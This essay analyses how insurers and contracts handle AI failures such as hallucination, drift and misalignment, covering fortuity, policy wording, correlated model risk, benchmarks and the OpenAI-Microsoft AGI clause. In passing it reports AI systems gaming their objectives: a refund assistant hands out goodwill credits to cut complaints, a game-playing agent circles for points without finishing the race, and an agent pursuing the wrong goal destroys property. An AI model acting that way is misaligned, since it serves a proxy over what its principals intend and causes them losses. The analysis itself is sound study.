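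| A manager corrects the rule in December, but customers it misled complain in January | Yes | Yes, since few customers claim | The errors, but not the claims |
| A customer wins a lawsuit in December | Yes | No | Yes |

Every failure in the table is foreseeable, so foreseeability cannot be what decides whether the insurer pays.

### If every model makes mistakes

Some people might still think that nobody can insure against hallucination. The argument would run as follows:

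1. Every company that deploys a language model knows that it will sometimes be wrong.
2. If enough customers use the model, some of its errors will cause losses.
3. Insurance does not cover losses that the policyholder knows will happen.
4. Therefore, insurance cannot cover losses from hallucination.

The first two premises are sound. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and 2 per cent of the wrong answers lead to a claim. The retailer should expect 20 claims a month. If the claims arise independently, the chance of a month with none is about one in 500 million.

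The third premise is true of a particular loss that the policyholder knows about, but not of the general fact that losses will happen. A company with 5,000 delivery vans knows that some will crash this year, but not which ones, and it can still insure them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Montrose* explains that individual losses must be unpredictable, while the total should be predictable. An individual loss can sometimes be insured even if it is certain to happen. *Fortuity The Unnamed Exclusion* (Cozen and Bennett, 1985) gives the example of life insurance, which covers an event that is sure to happen at an unknown time.

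Even when the retailer knows the error rate, therefore, which answers are wrong and which customers claim is still a matter of chance. The rate may also rise next month for reasons the retailer neither knows about nor controls.

The stricter "substantial probability" test could revive the argument if a court applied it to a whole month of answers instead of to each answer. The chance that any one answer leads to a claim is 1 per cent of 2 per cent, or one in 5,000, which is not substantial, but the chance of at least one claim in a month is nearly 100 per cent. Applying the test to the whole month would make every large business uninsurable, including the delivery company, so it is better to apply it to each answer.

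Insurers have used a similar argument about software before. In the late 1990s, it was well known that programs storing years as two digits might fail on 1 January 2000. Cozen O'Connor's *Y2K The First Party Property Perspective* reported that many insurers saw lack of fortuity as a potential "silver bullet" against claims. The law firm thought the argument would defeat many claims, but not all. The argument was stronger then than it is for chatbots, because companies knew the date of the failure and could search their programs for the fault.

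### Twenty-five claims or one event

A loss can be a matter of chance and still not be worth insuring. If the retailer's 20 expected claims a month cost $400 each, it should expect to pay $8,000. In about 96 months out of 100, it would have 12 to 29 claims, costing $4,800 to $11,600. These claims are a running cost, like the wrongful refunds the retailer expects every month.

The position changes when errors share a cause. Suppose somebody enters a wrong returns rule, the assistant repeats it to 1,250 customers, and 25 of them claim $400 each. Under its insurance policy, the retailer bears the first $5,000 of each event's cost, called the retention. If each claim is a separate event, none exceeds the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If the 25 claims are one event, they total $10,000 and the insurer pays $5,000.

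The policies in *Montrose* defined an occurrence as an accident, "including continuous or repeated exposure to conditions". The retailer could argue that its customers were repeatedly exposed to the same wrong rule. Many American courts also count events by cause rather than by the number of people harmed, which would support treating the 25 claims as one.

The retailer might then argue that its 20 ordinary claims are also one event because they all came from the model's tendency to make mistakes. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would owe $3,000 in an average month and would regularly be paying one of the retailer's running costs. A policy could prevent this by treating claims as one event only if they result from the same faulty instruction, document or software change, and not merely from the same model.

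With larger claims, the two sides would swap positions. Suppose the policy also has a limit of $250,000 per event, payable on top of the retention, and the 25 claims are for $40,000 each. The retailer would recover $875,000 if the claims were separate events, assuming the policy has no lower overall limit, but only $250,000 if they were one event. The retailer does better with one event when claims are below $15,000 each, and with 25 events when they are above that. When they sign the policy, neither side can know which reading it will later prefer, so this is a good time to agree on one.

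If the retailer discovers the wrong rule in December and its policy renews on 1 January, the new insurer may refuse claims that arrive in January because the retailer already knew about the errors. Many professional policies let the policyholder report a problem before anyone has claimed, so that later claims fall under the policy in force when the problem was reported. The retailer should report the errors in December, even though it expects that 98 per cent of the misled customers will never claim.

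### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, what a developer must plan for depends on what is foreseeable. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI. The intended purpose comes from the developer's instructions, technical documents and sales materials, so a use that would otherwise be misuse can count as intended if a brochure describes it.

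Suppose the developer of the retailer's hiring classifier sells it to rank applications for warehouse jobs. A manager who already has access to the scores uses them to choose which existing staff to promote. The developer did not intend this use but could easily have predicted it.

Under *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and evaluate those that may emerge from foreseeable misuse. They must reduce the risks as far as technically feasible, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and give the companies using the system the information they need. They must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Under the Act, a lawful system can therefore have a known rate of failure.

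Hiring systems are on the Act's high-risk list, but a refund assistant probably would not be. The EU has postponed these duties for listed systems until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The Act's definition does not decide who pays when misuse causes a loss. Software warranties often exclude "misuse" without qualification, which could free a developer from paying for losses from uses the Act requires it to plan for. A customer could ask to limit the exclusion to uses that the instructions clearly forbid. An insurer might treat every hazard in the developer's risk file as an expected loss. The reasoning in *Johnstown* would count against this, because a developer can record that something might happen without knowing that it will.

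### Whether publishing failures backfires

Many developers publish system cards, which describe how a model performed in tests and where it tends to fail. A cautious lawyer might advise against publishing them. If a card states that a model sometimes invents company policies, a customer who suffers that failure can argue that the developer foresaw it. An insurer can argue that any customer who read the card knew about the problem, and a party that gave an indemnity can argue that the customer should have known.

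The worry seems exaggerated for general warnings. A court could find that a chatbot's wrong answers were foreseeable without a system card. The card also gives the developer some protection, since a customer who has read it will find it harder to claim that the developer promised perfect answers. As for insurance, the city in *Johnstown* had received official letters about its own landfill, whereas a retailer learns much less about any particular loss from a card that describes a model's general behaviour.

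Silence about known defects also causes problems. The Second Circuit accepted that a policyholder who fraudulently conceals an important fact cannot recover. If the retailer's insurer asks about known defects and the retailer hides what it has read, it could lose its cover for every claim, not only those involving defects the card described. Developers of high-risk systems in the EU will not be allowed to stay silent either. Insurers also need to know what goes wrong before they can price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls loss data the foundation of any insurance market, and notes that many cases settle out of court, which leaves the public record incomplete.

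The lawyer has a better point about precise warnings. Suppose a card reports that the model misstates the deadline for returning gifts in 30 per cent of conversations about gift returns. The retailer has 2,000 such conversations a month, so it should expect 600 wrong answers, leading to 12 claims costing $4,800. If it lets the assistant keep answering those questions, a New York court might call this a calculated risk and uphold cover, but an Illinois court might decide that the retailer had reason to know a loss was substantially probable. A developer that wants to keep its customers insured therefore has some reason to write "may make mistakes" instead of giving the figure, although the figure is far more useful.

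Policy wording can remove much of this incentive. It could state that a published error rate or general warning does not count as knowledge of a loss. The company would be treated as having that knowledge only once a senior manager has learned of a specific fault in its own system and has had, say, five working days to correct it. The retailer could then read the card and test its assistant on gifts without losing cover for what it finds, as long as it acts on the results.

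### When everyone uses the same model

Some failures happen by chance and nobody knows about them in advance, yet insurers still struggle to cover them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it has only about a 0.15 per cent chance of paying more than $20 million in any year.

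Now suppose all 1,000 retailers use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update harms every one of them. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collects $15 million a year in premiums, it would need 67 years of premiums to cover that $1 billion.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this as the one new problem AI poses for insurability. They paired each of 55 AI threats with each of 26 insurance products, endorsements and types of exclusion, and coded the pairs by what insurers had said publicly. Insurers had taken a position on 461 of the 1,430 pairs. They claimed to offer cover in about 53 per cent of those cases, were unclear in 28 per cent, and excluded cover in 20 per cent.

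Leung and colleagues also judged representative threats against six conditions for insurability, adapted from a list published in 1982. Losses should happen by chance, be independent of one another, and have a probability and size that can be estimated. The largest possible loss should be limited, the premium should be acceptable to both sides, and the policyholder should not be causing the loss on purpose. The table gives five of their eight results.

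| Threat | Chance | Can be estimated | Independent | Limited size | Acceptable premium | Not deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Staff using unapproved AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Failure of a shared model provider | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

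The results for hallucination and drift depend on what causes the failure. Random wrong answers at different companies are largely independent, but a provider's update can make thousands of assistants hallucinate at once. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 was drift that affected many customers because Anthropic had changed the product they shared. An insurer that relied on the "Yes" under independence could be selling cover against the failure in the last row.

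The study measures what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay. Leung and colleagues counted hallucination as covered if a product page mentioned it, without seeing the policy, and they describe their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. By this count, AIUC's insurance covers 44 of the 55 threats, while Munich Re's much older aiSure covers 12. Broad marketing language probably explains much of the difference.

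A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products claimed to cover it. Seven products claimed to cover drift, but the study recorded no incidents of it. That count is probably too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported declines during those years. Public collections of incidents probably miss gradual declines because no single bad answer is newsworthy.

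Leung and colleagues consider six ways of handling a shared failure. They expect companies to start by getting indemnities from model providers and arranging a second provider as a backup. Groups of similar companies might then insure one another. Reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and government support would come later, if at all. A catastrophe bond pays when a public measurement, such as a storm's strength, crosses a set level. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and a measure such as hours of downtime might not track insured losses. In the meantime, Leung and colleagues expect insurers to cap or exclude losses from a single provider's failure, so a retailer should look for such wording when its policy renews.

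Underwriters' estimates of AI losses still rest mainly on opinion. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 survey responses, 94 per cent of them from underwriters, and analysed four possible losses. Respondents were most concerned about AI giving a professional firm's clients wrong advice. They rated its plausibility at 2.82 out of 5 and its potential size at 3.8, which multiply to a score of 10.72 out of 25, or "moderate". Elsewhere the association's report gives a plausibility of 2.73 and a score of 10.37, which is also "moderate".

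Of those who answered about wrong advice, 58 per cent thought a loss might reach the policy's full limit, and 89 per cent thought clients were managing the risk adequately. No scenario had more than 19 responses, so the 58 per cent represents at most 11 people. Many respondents found the questions hard because insurers had little data on claims or on how their clients used AI. The survey measured each loss as a share of one policy's limit, so its "moderate" rating does not account for the same model failing for a thousand policyholders at once.

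## What the difficulty of drafting shows about the concepts

Insurers name hallucination and drift in their product descriptions, but they tend to avoid the word "misalignment" and refer to narrower things, such as unauthorised actions. A sceptic could take this as evidence that something is wrong with the concept:

1. Companies with money at stake have reason to define the failures they fear.
2. Those companies have replaced "misalignment" with narrower terms.
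3. They would have used the category if it gave settled verdicts on real cases.
4. Therefore, it does not give settled verdicts.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument is also appealing because a company loses money when it writes a bad definition, while a researcher usually doesn't.

### Reading too much into standard forms

Companies do have this incentive, but it has had little time to work. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, told analysts in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini reports. An insurer that has paid almost no AI claims has had little chance to discover which of its definitions fail. Insurers also copy one another. If twenty of them file Verisk's exclusion, only Verisk has thought hard about the wording. Marketing departments choose words that customers recognise, and more retailers have probably heard of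 hallucination than of misalignment.

The evidence that companies have replaced the term is limited to public descriptions, such as the account of CFC's new wording in *Insurers rethink policy wording as AI risks rise* (Rosanes, 2026). The study by Leung and colleagues is also limited to public descriptions.

Most signed policies are private, and so are the triggers in many large contracts. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to pay the remaining $35 billion within five business days, but the definition of that event is redacted in the public filing. If an insurer and an AI developer had agreed on a definition of misalignment, outsiders might know just as little about it. It may also be wrong to say that insurers replaced "misalignment", since there is no sign that they tried the term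 and gave it up.

### Definite facts that no policy mentions

A category can be clear and still be useless in a contract. Ordinary fire insurance pays whether lightning or faulty wiring started the fire, so the policy need not mention lightning, but that doesn't make "lightning" vague. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, thinks that many AI risks are existing risks in a new form, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of a loss. If the retailer's insurance covers money that the assistant wrongly pays out, the insurer has little reason to ask what goal the assistant was pursuing.

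Proving misalignment may also cost too much. Suppose there is a definite fact about whether the assistant gave away $150,000 in goodwill credits because it was pursuing a low complaint rate, and a team with access to the model's internal activity can always discover that fact for $200,000. No sensible retailer would make that fact a trigger for a loss of that size. For a $50 million loss, the same investigation would cost little by comparison. Misalignment triggers, if anyone uses them, will therefore probably appear in large, individually negotiated contracts, which outsiders are least likely to see.

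Parties sometimes leave a term vague or missing on purpose. Scott and Triantis explain this mainly by the cost of drafting and litigation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe another motive, which economists call strategic ambiguity. Parties may omit a term they could easily specify because including it would distort behaviour they can't specify. For instance, a school that pays teachers according to test scores encourages them to teach to the test.

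The retailer has a similar problem. It can measure complaints easily but has no good measure of whether the assistant treats customers sensibly. If the developer earns a bonus only for keeping complaints below 1 per cent, it has a reason to let the assistant buy off customers who might complain. A fixed fee and a duty of reasonable care might work better, even though the contract would be less precise.

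The public wording therefore supports only a weaker claim, that insurers have not yet found it worthwhile to put misalignment in their standard policies.

### No vehicles in the park

It may often be unclear whether an AI system is misaligned, but it is also often unclear whether someone took "reasonable care", and courts apply that standard every day. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this kind of uncertainty "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, and thought that general rules could never be entirely free of it.

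One of his reasons was that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and another was that their own aims are partly unsettled. The park's managers may not have decided how much peace and quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment before a child arrives with an electric toy car.

The retailer likewise had never decided what preventing a complaint was worth before its assistant gave away the goodwill credits. The credits cost at least $107 for each complaint they prevented. The retailer would surely have objected to that figure, but if it had been $5, the retailer might have had no definite intention either way.

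Open texture is only a partial defence of "misalignment" as a contract term. Courts can apply "reasonable care" because they have many past cases, professional standards and expert witnesses to guide them. They have no comparable body of decisions on misalignment, so it would be much harder to predict how a court would read a clause that used the word today, even if the word is no vaguer in principle.

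Researchers can work with a concept that has clear central cases and disputed edges. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checked its multiple-choice test of misalignment by giving it to GPT-5.2. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. It evidently classified the central cases the same way as the people who wrote the questions. But they had made the misaligned answers obvious on purpose, so the result doesn't help with borderline cases like the goodwill credits, which are the ones that lead to disputes.

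Some researchers also break the concept into smaller parts, much as insurers do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes separate failures, each with several tests. Before accepting a test, the researchers read roughly 25 questions and 25 responses to check that the marked answers were right and that the test produced the behaviour in question rather than just confusion about the instructions.

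### Four gaps in a definition

People often call "hallucination", "drift" and "misalignment" vague, but the drafting problems in earlier sections come from four different gaps:

- **No agreed reference point.** A failure is a departure from something, and the parties may not agree on what. It could be the truth, a source document, or one of several people's intentions.
- **No threshold.** The parties agree on the direction of failure but not on how much of it counts.
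- **No test for a state of mind.** The definition depends on what a system knew or pursued, and the parties have no cheap way to find out.
- **No boundary for the system.** It is unclear whether "the AI" includes its documents, tools, instructions and human reviewers.

Only the missing threshold is vagueness in the strict sense. A missing reference point or boundary is closer to ambiguity, because there are several distinct candidates and the contract has to specify one. A missing test for a state of mind is a problem of proof.

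In the table, a score of 0 means there is no gap or a few words can close it, 1 means a contract can close it with some effort, and 2 means nobody has a cheap and reliable way to close it. The scores are judgements, so adding them up would suggest more precision than they have.

| Gap | Hallucination | Drift | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 1: truth and source can disagree, but a contract can rank them | 0: the parties can record a dated baseline | 2: developer, retailer, customer and public may want different things, or may not have decided |
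| Threshold | 1: many answers are plainly false, but the acceptable rate and severity need numbers | 1: scores vary by chance, so the contract needs a tolerance band | 2: no accepted unit measures how far behaviour departs from an intention |
| State of mind | 0: graders usually need only the output and the source | 0: the scores are enough | 2: experts disagree even with full access to the model |
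| Boundary | 1: the error may come from a retrieved document | 1: servers, settings or customers may have changed | 1: a bad goal may come from the model or from the retailer's instructions |

Hallucination would score higher for some products. For *HalluGen* (2025), two experts marked the hallucinated parts of 50 images, and their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30. Even for text, *Mycelium* (2026) found that some benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, grade whole responses while others grade individual claims or stretches of text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that what counts as a hallucination differs between summaries, dialogue and computer code. The gap is manageable because a contract for one product can specify the task and the unit to be graded.

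Hallucination scores 0 for state of mind, even though the word suggests a mind that misperceives something. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports a philosophical objection that models cannot misperceive the truth because they are indifferent to it. The parties can ignore this debate because the retailer's customers lose the same amount whichever side is right.

The boundary can decide whether the goodwill credits were misalignment at all. If "the system" includes the retailer's instruction to keep complaints low, the system pursued a badly chosen goal. If it means only the model, the model did roughly what its customer asked. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this dependence as

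> *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as prompts and tools, and *C* is the setting, including its users and supervisors. They give the example of two medical assistants that use the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks for the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone cannot tell these products apart.

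Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models in four setups, producing 180 transcripts. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score for that behavior to the maximum but did not change another's. The retailer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

A drafter can close all the gaps in "hallucination" and still have a definition that most people would recognise, but the same is not true of "misalignment". To close its gaps, the drafter would have to rank the sources of instruction, set limits in dollars, list the system's parts and stop asking what the system knew or pursued. The result would be very close to the unauthorised-action clause for the refund assistant, which treats innocent and deliberate breaches alike.

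That leaves out why the system misbehaved, which is the part of the concept researchers most need because it helps them predict what the system will do next. The retailer's insurer would also want to know this when it sets next year's premium, but not necessarily when it decides whether to pay this year's claim.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem as people who draft contracts. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a system with a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation. On their account, a system is misaligned when it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from what the relevant humans value. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets that gave points,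 without finishing the race.

Economists call a contract "complete" if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. Real contracts almost never do. A farmer may promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay if the peas are rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons reward functions do. Drafters and designers both overlook some situations and have to stop working on the details at some point. A drafter may omit a condition because nobody could prove it in court, while a designer may omit one because no known training method can teach it. Both may also postpone a decision until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely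 unavoidable".

Language models learn largely from human writing and feedback, so the idea of a designer writing down a formula describes them less well. But feedback covers only a sample of situations, and the developer still has to hope the model extends it correctly to the rest.

If this comparison is right, it weakens the sceptic's argument. A complete contractual definition of misalignment would have to state what the relevant people want in every situation the assistant might face. If anyone could write that, the developer could have used it to train the assistant. The difficulty of drafting the clause would then be the alignment problem in another form, which is a reason to think the problem is real.

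Contracts and reward functions differ in what happens when a situation arises that they don't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase that appears in its path because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract.

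Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's reward function would not help much. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation, instead of giving them a fixed list of values.

The robot also lacks the worker's reasons to care. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software agents cannot. However, while a worker has her own interests, designers can at least try to make an AI system share theirs.

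Predicting norms has become much easier since 2018. *Reading the Room* (2026) continues research on norm prediction under the name "normative competence", and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that language models are already "superb receivers" of what human-written contracts leave unsaid. But a model can identify a norm and still fail to act on it, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

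For the retailer, a contract and an instruction differ mostly in when gaps get filled. If its contract with the developer does not mention goodwill credits, a court can later decide what a reasonable developer would have done. But an assistant whose instructions do not mention them acts at once, and may do so 3,000 times before anybody notices. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends continuing dispute resolution for such gaps. The retailer could apply this by having the assistant ask a manager once its credits reach a set total.

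### Borrowing a definition from a benchmark

A contract could refer to a score on a published benchmark instead of defining misalignment. This works only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests, a property that psychologists call construct validity.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often in alignment benchmarks with targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Parties who wrote one of these benchmarks into a contract to avoid disputes over definitions could therefore still face those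 disputes, and the contract could lack any allowance for chance variation in scores.

Safety benchmarks also rarely distinguish small harms from large ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state whose values determine what counts as harm, which would supply the missing reference point.

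They also show how little a failure rate reveals about money. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 per cent of tests involving copyrighted material. To turn this into a yearly cost for a medium-sized service, Yu and colleagues multiply it by four other rough estimates:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in the benchmark | 0.6% |
| Share of real queries that are relevant attacks | 1% |
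| Share of infringements that lead to litigation | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
| Average damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. At the high end of the damages range, about $2.9 million per case, the same failure rate would imply about $1.25 million a year. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast. An insurer would need all five numbers, and the benchmark supplies only one.

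Some evidence suggests that alignment is more than a collection of unrelated behaviours. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports tests of 37 behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds that they share a general factor, which means roughly that models that did well on some tended to do well on the others. If so, "misalignment" may name something real that a list of narrower failures would miss.

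However, a general factor can have a simpler cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a dominant factor in tests of models' abilities appeared to be mostly a proxy for model size. A factor in alignment tests might likewise reflect how much safety training each developer did. Even a sound measure of alignment would describe a model's general tendencies, while a claim usually concerns one event. A well-aligned model can still cause a loss, just as a careful driver can cause an accident.

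### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

Parties who can't agree on a definition can instead choose who will decide. The best-known attempt to do this in an AI contract involved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and received rights to some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists questions this definition leaves open, such as which humans the system has to outperform, and whether a system counts as AGI if legal or ethical concerns keep it out of use.

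The companies later tried a profit threshold. Willison cites a 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure than intelligence, but a very profitable advertising system could have met it without being generally intelligent. The test also seems to have depended on a forecast of what the systems could earn rather than on recorded profits.

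OpenAI could originally declare AGI by itself, according to TechRadar. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced that its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters put at about 20 per cent, would continue until the panel verified AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.

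The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel or what standard it would apply. The leaders of both companies had also questioned the concept of AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called it "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause. The two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel before they settled on a date.

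This is better evidence for the sceptic than anything in the insurance market, because the parties used a contested concept and then gave it up. But the same amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers, so the companies may have dropped the clause as part of a wider bargain.

The question of AGI is also harder to delegate than the question of misalignment in one respect. The AGI panel would have had to make one enormous decision with no earlier cases to guide it, whereas a misalignment panel could hear many smaller claims and build a record that later drafters could use.

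Such a panel would be too expensive for the retailer's usual disputes, and its members would need access to the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate the company's models and safeguards. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessors do not decide who should pay, but a contract for a very large risk could give a similar group that job.

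A cheaper option is to make the contract depend on a decision that somebody will make anyway. Reuters gives the example of companies that buy experimental drugs and owe the seller more money if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. Catastrophe bonds have moved towards using facts such as wind speed at a named place, after disputes that included a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. The refund assistant's transaction log serves the same purpose as a wind-speed reading. No regulator yet routinely makes findings of misalignment that a contract could use the way drug contracts use approvals.

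### How Merck's claim changed cyber insurance

Insurers have left an important term undefined before, and changed the wording after an expensive dispute. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It damaged about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed roughly $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

Merck's policies covered all risks that they did not exclude. The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey court nevertheless ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeal court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and that a cyberattack that reached a drug company through accounting software did not qualify.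 Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court decided the case.

The trial judge observed that insurers had known about cyberattacks by governments for years and had not changed the exclusion. Insurers had changed it by the time of the appeal ruling. The Lloyd's Market Association published model exclusions for cyber war in November 2021. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers that, from the end of March 2023, standalone cyber policies would have to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

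The new wording added a procedure for attribution, which the old exclusion lacked. It also moved the threshold to "significantly impair", which is still vague, so "war" remains an imprecise concept. The old policies, as they stood in 2016, did not settle whether an attack like NotPetya was excluded. That did not show that a better clause was impossible, because no claim had yet been large enough to make insurers write one.

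The change came almost six years after the attack. The standard AI exclusions date only from 2025, and no court has yet decided a major claim about an AI agent that destroyed something while pursuing the wrong goal. If one does, insurers will probably respond as they did to Merck, by describing the acts and losses they do not want to cover and leaving the definition of misalignment to researchers.
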